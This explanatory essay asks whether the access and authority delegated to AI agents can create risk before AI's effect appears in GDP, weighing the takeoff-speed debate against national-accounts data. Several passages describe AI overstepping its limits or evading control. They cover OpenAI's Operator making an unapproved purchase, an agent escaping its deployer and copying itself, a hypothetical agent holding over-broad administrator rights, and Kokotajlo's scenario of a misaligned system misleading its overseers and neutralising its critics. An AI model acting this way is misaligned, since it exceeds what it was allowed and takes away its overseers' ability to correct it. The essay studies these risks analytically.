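# Whether authority delegated to AI can create risk before it shows up in GDP

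## What are delegated authority and economic output, and why compare them?

Delegated authority means the actions and decisions that people have allowed an artificial intelligence (AI) system to carry out on their behalf. Economic output is the value of what people and firms produce, which governments measure as gross domestic product (GDP). Some observers take AI's small effect on output so far as a sign that the danger is also small. Others think the authority people give AI systems can create risk well before any effect shows up in GDP.

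An AI system's authority can be out of proportion to its economic effect. For example, a company might use two AI systems. The first writes advertising copy, and a marketing manager reads each text before it goes out. The company used to pay an agency $400,000 a year for this work and now pays $30,000 for the software. The second system deletes duplicate files from the cloud storage that holds the company's customer records and backups, saving perhaps $3,000 a year. The engineer who set it up gave it administrator rights because narrower rights kept producing error messages. With those rights, it could also delete the backups, copy the customer records elsewhere, or open new accounts with rights of their own.

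The copywriter saves more than a hundred times as much money as the storage cleaner, but the storage cleaner could do far more harm if the software pursued goals nobody intended. This example was constructed to illustrate the difference, so it isn't evidence of how common such arrangements are, which is much of what the dispute is about.

### The terms

A misaligned system is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. In an essay on AI as a "normal technology" published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of a robot that is told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible and ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Nobody wanted the robot to steal, but the instruction didn't rule it out. In misuse, by contrast, someone wants the harm.

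An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take actions beyond producing text for a person to read. A chatbot that drafts a tenant's letter to the landlord would be an agent if it also sent the letter and paid the rent.

A house-sitter can illustrate the terms for access. The front-door key is a credential, which in computing means a password, key or token that lets its holder into a computer system. When the owner says the sitter may use the kitchen but not the study, that is a permission, an authorization to perform a given kind of action on a given system. The job of watering the plants and deciding how much water they need is the delegated authority. Effective access is everything the sitter can reach or change, whether or not anyone approved it, including the study if nobody locked it and the car if its keys hang in the hall.

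The gap between authority and effective access has already appeared on a small scale in a real agent. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for Apollo Research, which studies the risk of losing control of AI, describe a user who told OpenAI's agent Operator only to find the cheapest option. Operator made a purchase, although OpenAI had trained it to ask before buying anything. The user had delegated only a search, but the agent's effective access included the means to pay. Stix and colleagues class this as a deviation, too minor and too easily contained to count as a loss of control.

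Value added is the value of what a producer makes minus the cost of the inputs it bought, and GDP is the sum of value added across a country. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026) gives an example from Hannah Rubinton, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. If an American store buys a sofa from China for $500 and sells it for $1,000, US GDP mostly records the $500 difference. If an American workshop had built the same sofa from scratch, GDP would include the workshop's $500 as well as the store's, for the full $1,000. The calculation does not record who has authority over the warehouse.

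### Leverage from access and leverage from dependence

Leverage here means the ability to cause or threaten large effects, and an AI system can have it for two quite different reasons.

The storage cleaner has leverage from access, since it can do damage directly with rights it already holds. The copywriting software's leverage, if it has any, comes from the company's dependence on it. If the company has let its agency contract lapse and dismissed the two people who used to write copy in-house, switching the software off in the busiest quarter would leave the company without advertisements. Its managers may therefore tolerate odd behavior from the software for longer than they should, even if the software did nothing to bring this about.

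An AI system's share of economic output mainly indicates how much people depend on it. If one system were responsible for a tenth of a country's output, stopping it would be ruinous, and everyone involved would know that. Looking at a system's permissions is mainly useful for assessing its access, and therefore what it could do now, regardless of its past earnings.

The word "mainly" matters in both cases because there are exceptions. Cheap things can be indispensable. A household pays little for tap water but cannot manage three days without it, and value added reflects the price paid, not the loss if the supply stopped. Access can also turn into dependence, since an agent with administrator rights can rearrange the systems around it until removing it would break them.

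Economic pressure can also widen AI systems' access. Stix and colleagues expect this pressure to grow and to put AI systems into higher-stakes settings with wider permissions. If it were the only route to wide permissions, access and output would rise roughly together, and separating them would have little practical use. The case for watching access separately therefore rests on other routes, such as haste, convenience and default settings, which can widen permissions even when there is little if any economic pressure, as with the engineer on Friday afternoon.

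### How growth became a yardstick for AI

Writers on AI risk use "takeoff" to mean the transition from AI having modest effects on the world to having overwhelming ones. They have made the speed of this transition a central debate in the field, so they needed a way to measure it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they might last, with a fast one taking minutes to days and a slow one taking decades or centuries. But the research group AI Impacts notes that the criteria for saying a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous.

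In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed using economic output to distinguish slow AI takeoffs from fast ones. By his definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. At 3 percent growth a year, roughly the recent pace, the world economy doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 percent. Ajeya Cotra, another researcher, similarly defined "transformative" AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable.

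Christiano used output as an indicator of other things, including large military advantages. Critics of his definition questioned whether output would be a reliable indicator. In a discussion of the definition with Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of the fast view, argued that growth could stay ordinary right up to a catastrophe (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, argued that the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, could come years before growth picks up.

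Kokotajlo also reported repeatedly hearing that transformative AI must be more than five years away, because otherwise its massive economic applications would already be visible. People now make a similar argument about AI's danger rather than its timing, and they have recent figures to draw on. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper with most of its analysis completed in June 2026, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI's effects on aggregate productivity growth appear small so far, and that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a similar view from Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who borrowed Robert Solow's quip that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

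Neither the Federal Reserve economists nor Slok was writing about safety, but others have, and they disagree about where the danger lies. LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse* argues that the danger is people overestimating what AI can do and how much it will change, with a financial crisis as the likely result. The Intrinsic Perspective's *All the existential risk, none of the economic impact* argues the opposite, that intelligence is what makes an entity dangerous and that humans get to pursue GDP growth because they are the dominant species. Both arguments largely leave out what people have connected AI systems to. That access matters because agents can still hold administrator rights after a bubble bursts, and an intelligent system that can reach nothing has no obvious way to hurt anyone.

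Solow's quip is also an odd source of reassurance because, taken literally, it describes a technology that was already everywhere but did not show up in the statistics. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David on electric dynamos. Their productivity benefits took about forty years to appear after Edison's first central generating station, because factories had to be laid out differently first. Low productivity may mean that few people use a machine, or that many use it but have not yet learned how to profit from it. The Federal Reserve paper is better evidence on this than the quip because it examines adoption directly.

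GDP already includes firms' heavy spending on AI data centers, though economists disagree widely about its effect on growth. Goldman Sachs economists quoted by the Spokesman-Review concluded that AI investment made "basically zero" difference to US growth in 2025. EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) reports a far higher estimate from Slok for recent growth. Much of the dispute is over how to count imported equipment. Both figures concern the building of AI capacity, whereas the argument for calm concerns the use of AI. Spending on data centers is weak evidence of which agents hold which passwords.

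### The two positions at their strongest

People who worry about access argue that what a misaligned system can do depends on what it can reach, and that people grant access one setting at a time, usually to get a job done and seldom after weighing the worst case. Routine maintenance is especially prone to this, because software that backs up, scans or cleans everything needs access to everything. Stix and colleagues analyze risk through a system's deployment context, affordances (its opportunities for affecting the world) and permissions. They describe a possible "state of vulnerability" in which a sufficiently capable system has, or could get, enough access to cause a loss of control, and only a trigger such as misalignment or a malfunction is missing. Their definition does not include how much the system contributes to the economy. However, their argument is theoretical and concerns future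 systems, and they do not estimate the probability of this outcome.

Backup programs have held administrator rights for decades without taking over anything, which shows that access alone is not enough to create the risk. These programs follow steps that somebody wrote in advance. An AI agent works out its own steps toward a goal, so it might do a much wider range of things with the same rights, and its actions are much harder to check beforehand.

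Narayanan and Kapoor say the thing to watch is power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. People who are more worried about AI can accept that premise, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to be good at withholding power from AI. An organization lets a system near consequential decisions after it has proved reliable on lesser ones, and a system that takes instructions over-literally fails long before that. There is also a commercial reason to withhold power from unreliable systems: "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." One can add that low-value uses are easy to stop. Nobody reorganizes a company around a tool that saves $3,000 a year, so the owner can switch it off at the first sign of trouble and lose almost nothing. On this view, a small economic footprint limits the danger, because AI gets access to important decisions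 only after proving useful, and that usefulness shows up in the accounts.

Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, and they grant that an agent controlling almost every consumer device might cause catastrophic loss of data. They also mention an agent that escapes from a "relatively inconspicuous deployer" and copies itself, which resembles the storage cleaner's case. They treat this as part of catastrophic misalignment, the risk they consider most speculative.

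The two sides disagree about how people grant access. The staged process in Narayanan and Kapoor's account describes fairly well how a hospital adopts a diagnostic tool, where everyone can see that the decision is consequential. It is less convincing for the storage cleaner, because nobody at the company thinks of deleting duplicate files as a consequential decision. The company therefore skips the earlier tests, even though the access rights that come with the job are consequential.

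### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about output and danger tend to slide between three questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

The question of timing is whether people could lose control of AI before world economic growth speeds up. It concerns the whole world economy and a loss of control that may never happen. Kokotajlo thinks the loss could well come first, but allows that it might also come along with faster growth or years afterward. Someone might answer yes while thinking of a single powerful system inside a laboratory, and have no opinion about agents in ordinary firms.

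Depth of integration concerns whether organizations today could remove a low-value use of AI without consequence. The storage cleaner is easy to give up in business terms, because the company lived with duplicate files for years and could do so again. Removing it is harder in technical terms, because it is central to the company's systems and deleting the program would not close any accounts it had opened.

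Delegated authority and economic output can also be compared by how well each predicts which AI systems will later cause harm. A good predictor need not be a cause. Value added could predict harm fairly well if firms gave their most valuable systems the widest permissions, even though earning money does not itself cause harm. If the official list of permissions left out half of what a system can reach, that list could be a poor predictor.

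GDP measures a whole country's output, while a permission applies to one system, so GDP cannot be used to rank the copywriter against the storage cleaner. A fair test would compare the value each system adds with the access it holds, or the output of all AI in a country with all the access that AI has there. It would also have to separate the value a system adds while it works from the cost if it fails. The storage cleaner, for example, adds $3,000 a year but could destroy records worth millions. Stix and colleagues use economic impact in the second sense, as a stand-in for severity when they compare scenarios for losing control.

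Other economic measures may be useful even if GDP is not. Kokotajlo objected to using world output as a proxy but thought the market value of the leading AI projects would be a significantly better one.

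## What does GDP record when an AI system is put to work?

When a company puts an AI system to work, GDP records the resulting payments. The effect on total GDP is often smaller than the price of the software, and is sometimes zero.

### One subscription in the accounts

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles American GDP. A paper by three of its staff, *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025), gives the example of a software company that pays $25 to use an AI code generator for three months and then sells a custom program to a client for $100. The license fee is an intermediate input, something a firm buys and uses up in making something else, so the software company's value added is $75. The AI vendor buys no inputs in this example, so its value added is $25, of which $20 goes to wages and $5 is profit.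 Together, the two companies add $100 to GDP.

Suppose the software company had written the same program without AI and charged the same price. GDP would again be $100, all of it earned inside the software company. The AI subscription moved a quarter of that value to another firm without changing the total. The AI raises GDP only if it lets somebody produce more. The company might write a second program in the same three months, or need fewer programmers, so that the others can produce something elsewhere. Highfill and colleagues say productivity gains should appear in the software company's profits, but nobody can separate them from the rest of those profits.

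A company can save money with AI without raising GDP. The copywriting software from the earlier example costs $30,000 a year and replaced a $400,000 agency contract. If the agency and the software vendor buy no inputs of their own, the company's value added rises by $370,000, the vendor's rises by $30,000 and the agency's falls by $400,000. These changes sum to zero, so GDP stays the same until the agency's former staff do other paid work. The storage cleaner's $3,000 saving also adds nothing to GDP if it comes from a lower bill from a cloud provider.

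How AI software enters GDP also depends on who buys it. A personal ChatGPT subscription is consumption and counts directly in GDP, while a company's subscription for its employees is an intermediate input. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) list other direct routes into GDP, such as government use, exports, and the training of new models on rented computers, which counts as investment in research. They know of no data on how AI services divide between final buyers and firms, but assume that final buyers take a large share because most other firms have only begun to adopt AI.

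How a company obtains an AI system also affects what GDP records. In another of the BEA examples, a telecommunications company pays $100 for a finished AI customer-service program, and GDP includes the full $100 as investment. If the company builds the program itself, GDP includes the value of the research and the software, also as investment. If it rents the program by the quarter, the rent is an intermediate input. Statisticians could therefore record the same agent in three different ways, even if it answers the same customers and has the same access to their accounts.

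### Granting access leaves no entry

Measured by spending, GDP is consumption plus investment plus government spending plus exports, minus imports. Changing a system's permissions is none of these. The engineer who gave the storage cleaner administrator rights bought and sold nothing, and the price of the software did not change. Removing those rights would not be recorded in GDP either.

The tables behind GDP are detailed enough to distinguish three types of powered circular saw blade for woodworking, as Highfill and colleagues mention, but they have no product category for AI alone. According to Coyle and Poquiz's *Making AI Count*, the 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts, the rulebook that countries follow, introduces AI as a distinct asset. That should eventually give statisticians a better idea of what AI is worth. It would not help them measure what AI systems can access,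 because two copies of the same agent can have the same price and hold very different credentials.

Access can also last beyond the period that GDP measures. An administrator password issued in March may still work in December, even if nobody has paid for anything in between. Access affects GDP figures only when it causes someone to spend money, for example on a security audit or on recovering deleted files. The recovery firm's fee is then recorded as ordinary revenue.

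### What the statistics miss or catch late

Free software is an obvious gap in GDP. Rubinton and Patro (2026), in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, report that 55 percent of people and 37 percent of workers in the US used generative AI in August 2025. Those on a free plan paid nothing, so there was no sale to count. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, identify another gap in the AI that vendors bundle with other products. An office suite might gain an assistant that can read a firm's mail and files while the monthly invoice stays the same.

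Firms themselves may not know whether they use AI. In the Census Bureau surveys that Highfill and Samuels use, the share of companies that said they did not know rose from 6.7 percent for 2018 to 24.6 percent for 2022, though changes in the questions between surveys may explain some of the rise.

Improvements in quality are even harder to record. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index. If a subscription stays at $20 a month while the model behind it becomes able to do twice as much, real output rises only if the index treats the improvement as a price cut. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) point out in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff note, that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue, so falling prices can distort the result. Suppose the price of AI work falls by 90% and firms buy five times as much of it. Spending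 on AI halves, even though the number of agents holding credentials might have grown fivefold.

A revised price index for software can also raise real GDP without any change in what the software does. BEA's second estimate of US growth in the third quarter of 2026 was an annual rate of 4.3 percent, up from 3.4 percent in its first estimate. *Q3 GDP Revised Sharply Higher To 4.3%* (2026), a market commentary from Freedom Bunker, attributes about a third of that revision to a smaller adjustment for inflation and reports that BEA's new source data included a price index for software publishing. The commentary does not isolate the effect of software prices, which may have been small.

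Firms also take time to reorganize around new technology. Highfill and Samuels count about 13 years between Solow's 1987 remark about computers and a consensus that information technology had contributed substantially to US growth. Some of that delay was statistical, since BEA only began treating software purchases as investment in 1999. Soto and colleagues see a similar gap today. Experiments find that AI speeds up particular tasks, but productivity has not clearly risen faster in the industries most exposed to AI than in others. One reason is that a 10 percent gain on one task need not make a firm 10 percent more productive if the bottleneck is elsewhere.

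Highfill and Samuels looked for an effect by comparing industries that use AI heavily with those that don't, before and after AI became widespread. Their main model links AI to higher productivity, but the results weaken when they change their assumption about when the spread began, so the evidence is weak both for and against an effect. An agent can have access before any gain appears in GDP, because it gets its credentials on the day someone sets it up, while the firm may take years to learn to profit from it.

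### Data centers and US growth in 2025 and 2026

By contrast, building a data center raises investment before anyone uses the center, which is why Carpinelli and colleagues describe AI as appearing in the accounts "first not as a productivity boost but as spending."

How much spending on AI data centers adds to GDP depends largely on imports. According to The Spokesman-Review, computer equipment makes up roughly three-quarters of the cost of an AI data center, and American firms have much of that equipment made in Asia. Imports are subtracted in calculating GDP, so what a buyer pays a foreign server maker doesn't add to it. Economists who leave out that subtraction get very large numbers. Jason Furman of Harvard, whom Carpinelli and colleagues quote, attributed 92 percent of the growth in US demand in the first half of 2025 to information processing equipment and software.

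After subtracting technology imports, Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that technology investment contributed almost 0.3 percentage points to GDP growth in the first quarter of 2025, 0.6 in the second and 0.2 in the third, or about 20 percent of growth on average over the nine months. When they instead sum value added by industry, technology accounts for about 40 percent of growth in the first half of the year. The second method also counts what existing data centers and software firms sell, much of which is unrelated to AI. Both results are well above the near-zero estimate from Goldman Sachs and far below Furman's figure.

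Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* reports an estimate by Soto and colleagues that AI contributed 0.63 points, net of imports, to growth of 1.6 percent in the first quarter of 2026, or about two-fifths. By late July, Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) put growth in that quarter at 2.1 percent, which would lower AI's share to 30 percent if its contribution were still 0.63 points. Soto and colleagues had to infer AI's contribution from broad categories. For instance, their figure for power facilities includes electrical infrastructure for factories and utilities.

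The third quarter of 2026 was stronger. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* reports that, in the first estimate, investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent. In the revised figures that Freedom Bunker reports, fixed investment of all kinds added 2.10 points to growth, while net exports subtracted 3.21. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (roughly, "AI equipment imports lowered US GDP growth in the third quarter") cites analysts who put the reduction at about 1.5 points. That figure counts only the subtraction for imports. The same equipment had already been added to GDP as investment or inventory, so importing it did not by itself make the economy smaller.

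AI use could soon account for a larger share of GDP. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that a rack of 72 advanced AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install and rents for between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year, with running costs of around $0.2 million. If data centers stay full and rental prices hold, a year's sales would be of the same order as the investment, and GDP would rise to the extent that final users buy the services. Because AI's economic footprint could grow quickly, its small size today offers limited reassurance.

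### Adoption, activity and profit

The Census Bureau asks US firms every two weeks whether they have used AI. The share answering yes rose from 18 percent in November 2025 to 22 percent in July 2026. Soto and colleagues caution that such figures do not show how intensively firms use AI.

McKinsey's survey for *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, addresses delegation more directly. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, the share scaling up AI agents rose from 27 to 40 percent in a year, while the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. This could mean that companies are handing work to agents faster than they are profiting from it. It could also mean that profits lag adoption, or that gains grew at the companies that already had some. The figures don't show which systems the agents can access.

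Software development shows a similar gap. In research described by MIT Sloan in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads. An agent that changes code needs write access to the repository, even if the change is never released. However, the study measures activity and output, not delegated authority, and the added activity might come partly from people using AI suggestions and partly from agents acting on their own.

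The AI companies' own revenue is small relative to the economy. OpenAI's finance chief said its annualized revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, about 0.06 percent of a US GDP of roughly $31 trillion. Later figures are far higher but rest on unnamed sources. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualized revenue had topped $65 billion, and Axios reported in September that OpenAI's was near $70 billion. Together that would be about 0.4 percent of US GDP. This comparison overstates the two companies' size relative to the US economy, because some of their customers are abroad and they spend a good part of the money on computing bought from others. But it leaves out the AI services of Google, Microsoft and other companies.

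### When a small share matters a great deal

Economists have a standard reason for expecting that the failure of such a small producer would do limited damage. Hulten's theorem, which dates from 1978, gives the effect of a small disruption as:

change in total output (%) = (producer's sales ÷ GDP) × change in the producer's productivity (%)

*How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* (Baqaee, 2025) uses oil as an example. If oil sales equal 2 percent of GDP and oil producers become 1 percent less productive, total output falls by 0.02 percent. In a perfectly competitive economy, sales are enough to calculate the effect of such a small change, without further detail about supply chains, because the price of a good already reflects what slightly more or less of it is worth to every buyer.

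The theorem is less reliable for large changes. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, point out that Walmart and electricity production each have sales of about 4 percent of US GDP. Losing a large part of the electricity supply would do more damage than losing a large part of Walmart, because shoppers can go to another store, while most businesses can do very little without power. As electricity became scarce, its price would rise sharply and its share of spending would grow, so each further loss would hurt more than the one before. The theorem predicts equal damage in the two cases because it uses only the shares from before the disruption.

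The elasticity of substitution measures how easily people can replace one good with another. At an elasticity of 1, each good's share of total spending stays constant. At zero, people use goods in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels.

Take an input with a 1 percent share of the economy whose supply falls to 30 percent of its normal level. Hulten's theorem puts the loss of output at about 1.2 percent, which is 0.01 times the natural logarithm of 0.3. (The theorem works with logarithms, which are close to ordinary percentages only for small changes.) Baqaee and Farhi's simplest model, in which no workers can move between industries, allows an exact calculation. With an elasticity of 0.2, output as a fraction of its former level is:

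(0.01 × 0.3⁻⁴ + 0.99)^(−1/4) ≈ 0.82

That is a loss of about 18 percent, some fifteen times the first estimate. The same formula with other elasticities gives:

| Elasticity of substitution | Loss of total output |
|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 0.7% |
| 1 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% |
| 0.2 | 18% |
| 0.1 | 50% |
| 0 | 70% |

At an elasticity of 0.2, the scarce input's share of spending rises from 1 percent to about 55 percent. The theorem is still accurate for small disruptions. If supply falls by just 1 percent, both methods give a loss of about 0.01 percent. Baqaee and Farhi also derive a second-order correction that accounts for how the share begins to change. For the fall to 30 percent, it gives a loss of only about 4 percent, so even this correction greatly understates the loss from such a large disruption.

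Oil in the 1970s is a real but milder example of the same mechanism. Oil sales rose from 2 percent of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8 percent in 1980. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that the oil shocks reduced world output by 0.61 percent, compared with the 0.23 percent implied by Hulten's theorem.

The 18 percent depends heavily on how fast people can adapt. If workers can move freely into the affected industry, the model's loss drops to about 2 percent at the same elasticity. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) also finds that Hulten's theorem holds in the long run, once the economy has adjusted. *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026) models defaults that spread from firm to firm and shows that, in the short run, rigid production can make the failure of a single sector much worse than the theorem implies. Baqaee and Farhi cite several studies that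 find low elasticities between inputs over short periods, sometimes close to zero.

The size of the loss also depends on whether one supplier fails or all of them do. Baqaee and Farhi note that firms within an industry are mostly substitutes for each other, which softens the loss of any one of them. A company whose AI vendor goes down may be able to switch to a competitor the same day, but a fault common to all the leading models would leave it without an alternative. If AI services with sales of 0.4 percent of GDP fell to 30 percent of their previous level, output would fall by about half a percent under Hulten's theorem. The actual loss might be several times that if firms had dismissed the people who used to do the work, and revenue figures do not show whether they have.

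This arithmetic measures the loss of an input, so it applies to leverage from dependence but not to hostile use. If the storage cleaner deleted the customer records and the backups, the loss would depend on how hard they were to replace, not on what the cleaning software cost. An analyst could apply the same formulas to the records, but only after learning that the storage cleaner could delete them.

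## Could control be lost to AI before economic growth speeds up?

Christiano expects a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. AI Impacts quotes him as also expecting an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. If he is right, growth would speed up in stages, and people would see several years of extraordinary growth before AI became powerful enough to take control from them.

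Christiano's reason is that a crude version of a technology is easier to build than a good one, so it usually comes first. A crude version of very powerful AI would still have almost as large an effect as a good version. He expects AI that can produce growth of about 50 percent a year to arrive years before AI that can produce 100 percent. By the time anyone builds the most dangerous systems, companies will already have used weaker ones to transform the economy. He thinks most of the history of technology fits this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

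Christiano regards the difference between chimpanzees and humans as the best argument against his view that takeoff will probably be slow. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's, but chimpanzees are far worse at making technology, so a modest improvement might also turn a nearly useless AI into an overwhelming one. He replies that evolution wasn't selecting for technological skill, whereas AI developers train their systems to be useful and so could sell an AI even at the chimpanzee stage. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. He also warns that even a slow takeoff might last only a few years, so people could still fail to act in time.

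### Gradual progress can look sudden in GDP

*a slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. The AI part may grow steadily and quickly, but it starts so small that it hardly affects the total until it is about to overtake the rest.

For example, suppose AI makes up 0.4 percent of an economy and everything else grows by 3 percent a year. Growth of the whole economy depends on how fast the AI part multiplies:

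| Year | AI part triples every year | AI part grows fivefold every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 11% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 37% |
| 4 | 21% | 128% |
| 5 | 47% | 277% |

If the AI part triples every year, output doubles over years 2 to 5 and doesn't double within a single calendar year until year 7. That is a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition. If the AI part grows fivefold every year, output more than doubles in year 4, before any four-year doubling is complete, so the takeoff is fast. The AI part grows at a constant rate in both cases, and the first year of either would look like an ordinary good year for the economy.

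Christiano later proposed using AI revenue to test the two views before growth speeds up. The slow view implies that AI will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. The fast view allows almost any smaller figure, so under that view he treated each of the six tenfold steps from $10 million to $10 trillion as equally likely. Revenue of $100 billion a year would rule out four of those steps and triple the odds of a slow takeoff relative to a fast one. If the unconfirmed figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are right, revenue has already passed that level. However, someone who expects a fast takeoff from a new kind of AI can reply that they made no prediction about revenue from the current kind. In that case, today's revenue is much weaker evidence.

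### Two sets of abilities and two lags

In his 2020 reply to this way of thinking, Kokotajlo argues that growth will speed up because AI has gained certain abilities. He thinks other possible causes, such as fusion power or space mining, are unlikely to speed it up within twenty years. The effect on growth will take time, because companies have to design and test products, build factories and compete with established firms that have already paid their fixed costs.

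A point of no return would also result from AI's abilities, but perhaps from different ones and after a different lag. It would come before the growth if:

date of the dangerous abilities + their lag < date of the growth-producing abilities + their lag

Kokotajlo argues that nothing links the loss of control to AI with faster economic growth. Anyone who expects both at about the same time would have to show that the abilities needed for each are closely related, and that the lags between AI gaining those abilities and the two events are similar.

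Control could be lost to AI before economic growth speeds up, even if the abilities that drive growth arrive first. Suppose AI becomes able to transform industry in 2030, but companies need five years to reorganize around it. In 2032, a system becomes able to mislead the officials who oversee it, and it needs only a year to do so. The point of no return would then come in 2033, two years before the growth.

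Kokotajlo lists several ways this could happen. In one, an AI gains political influence while it is still too expensive for ordinary work. New abilities tend to appear first in costly systems and become cheaper later. To speed up the world economy, AI would probably have to do many jobs more cheaply than people do. But a political faction might need only one very capable AI adviser. If that adviser cost $1 million a day to run, the total would be $365 million a year, or about 0.001 percent of US GDP.

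A misaligned system might also win without taking over any government. Kokotajlo thinks it could be enough to neutralize the people who might stop it, because its position would then improve with time. If its developers' safety method had failed, the system would only have to persuade the authorities that the method had worked and that the critics were paranoid, which many respected people would probably be saying already. Kokotajlo's description of the opposition as a tiny group of researchers and bloggers is now out of date. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both urged a slower pace in September 2026. It would be harder now to persuade everyone that there is nothing to worry about, though it might still be no harder to persuade one company that one model is safe.

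In another scenario, rival superpowers keep their best AI to themselves, as they might in a cold war. The technology could speed up world economic growth but doesn't, because ordinary companies can't buy it. This explains the lack of faster growth better than it explains the loss of control, which would still depend on what the governments did with their AI and whether it was misaligned.

### European conquest before 1700

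Kokotajlo cites the European empires as a precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans from ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. World output still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity. The Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and growth picked up strongly only around 1850. For many of the conquered peoples, the point of no return had passed before growth sped up. Conquest could also be quick, as when Cortés took Mexico in two years.

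Christiano objected that growth was already unusual by 1700. By the estimates he cited, Britain's population grew by 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39 percent between 1500 and 1700. The world's population growth rate doubled between the same two periods, from 0.09 to 0.18 percent. These rates are low by today's standards but were high compared with earlier millennia. Kokotajlo accepted that the precedent was weaker than he had thought, and that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output. He still held that the point of no return had passed by the time the change in growth became visible.

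After their exchange, they disagreed less than their headline positions suggest. Christiano said he wouldn't be surprised if US output doubled in 15 years and then again in 7, with events becoming clearly strange during the second doubling. An observer might call the new growth a temporary recovery until that doubling was nearly over. But doubling in seven years takes growth of about 10 percent a year, so even in this scenario growth would be a strong signal by the time events became strange.

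Kokotajlo himself warns against relying heavily on the analogy. The conquerors were people who wanted land and wealth, and there was no question that they would pursue them. The history shows that a transfer of power can come before economic growth, but it doesn't help estimate how likely AI is to seek power.

### Are there more ways to be useful than to be dangerous?

Kokotajlo considers the objection that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can cause a point of no return, so some useful applications should arrive first and speed up growth. He replies that a few useful applications wouldn't be enough. To speed up growth, AI might have to take over an unusually large share of human tasks, say 30 percent, and by then it might well have mastered enough tasks to make at least one disaster possible.

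Whether this reply works depends on how many abilities a disaster requires. Suppose AI masters tasks in random order, and mastering any one of ten particular tasks is enough to reach a point of no return. Once AI has mastered 30 percent of all tasks, the chance that it has mastered at least one of those ten is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent. If a disaster instead requires five particular tasks together, the chance that AI has mastered all five at that same level is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 percent.

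AI doesn't master tasks in random order. Taking control of a country probably requires many skills, including some of the hardest, which favors the objection, but persuading a busy safety team to approve a flawed model might require only a few, which favors Kokotajlo. Christiano remained unconvinced for a different reason. By Kokotajlo's later account, Christiano expected AI products to take much less time to develop than earlier products, so companies could use each version and speed up the economy before a substantially better one existed.

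Another argument is that AI systems can learn most skills only on the job. A textbook can't fully teach a nurse to notice that a patient is getting worse, or a diplomat to tell when the other side is bluffing. If AI has to learn such things from experience, developers must deploy it widely, and this should affect economic output before the systems know enough to be dangerous.

This argument is strongest for skills that depend on the physical world or on long dealings with people. It is weaker for programming, because a computer can run a piece of code and check the result thousands of times without a customer. In the CORE-Bench test, a model has to reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. Commercial use may have helped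 them improve, but the test doesn't require any. A free chatbot can also learn about persuasion and negotiation from millions of conversations while adding almost nothing to GDP.

In an essay for The Intrinsic Perspective, Erik Hoel complains that AI brings existential risk without economic impact. The complaint is fair, and it is a reason to ask AI companies for better evidence when they describe their products as both world-changing and dangerous. But the lack of economic impact is evidence against the danger only if AI must become useful on a large scale before it can become dangerous, which Kokotajlo disputes.

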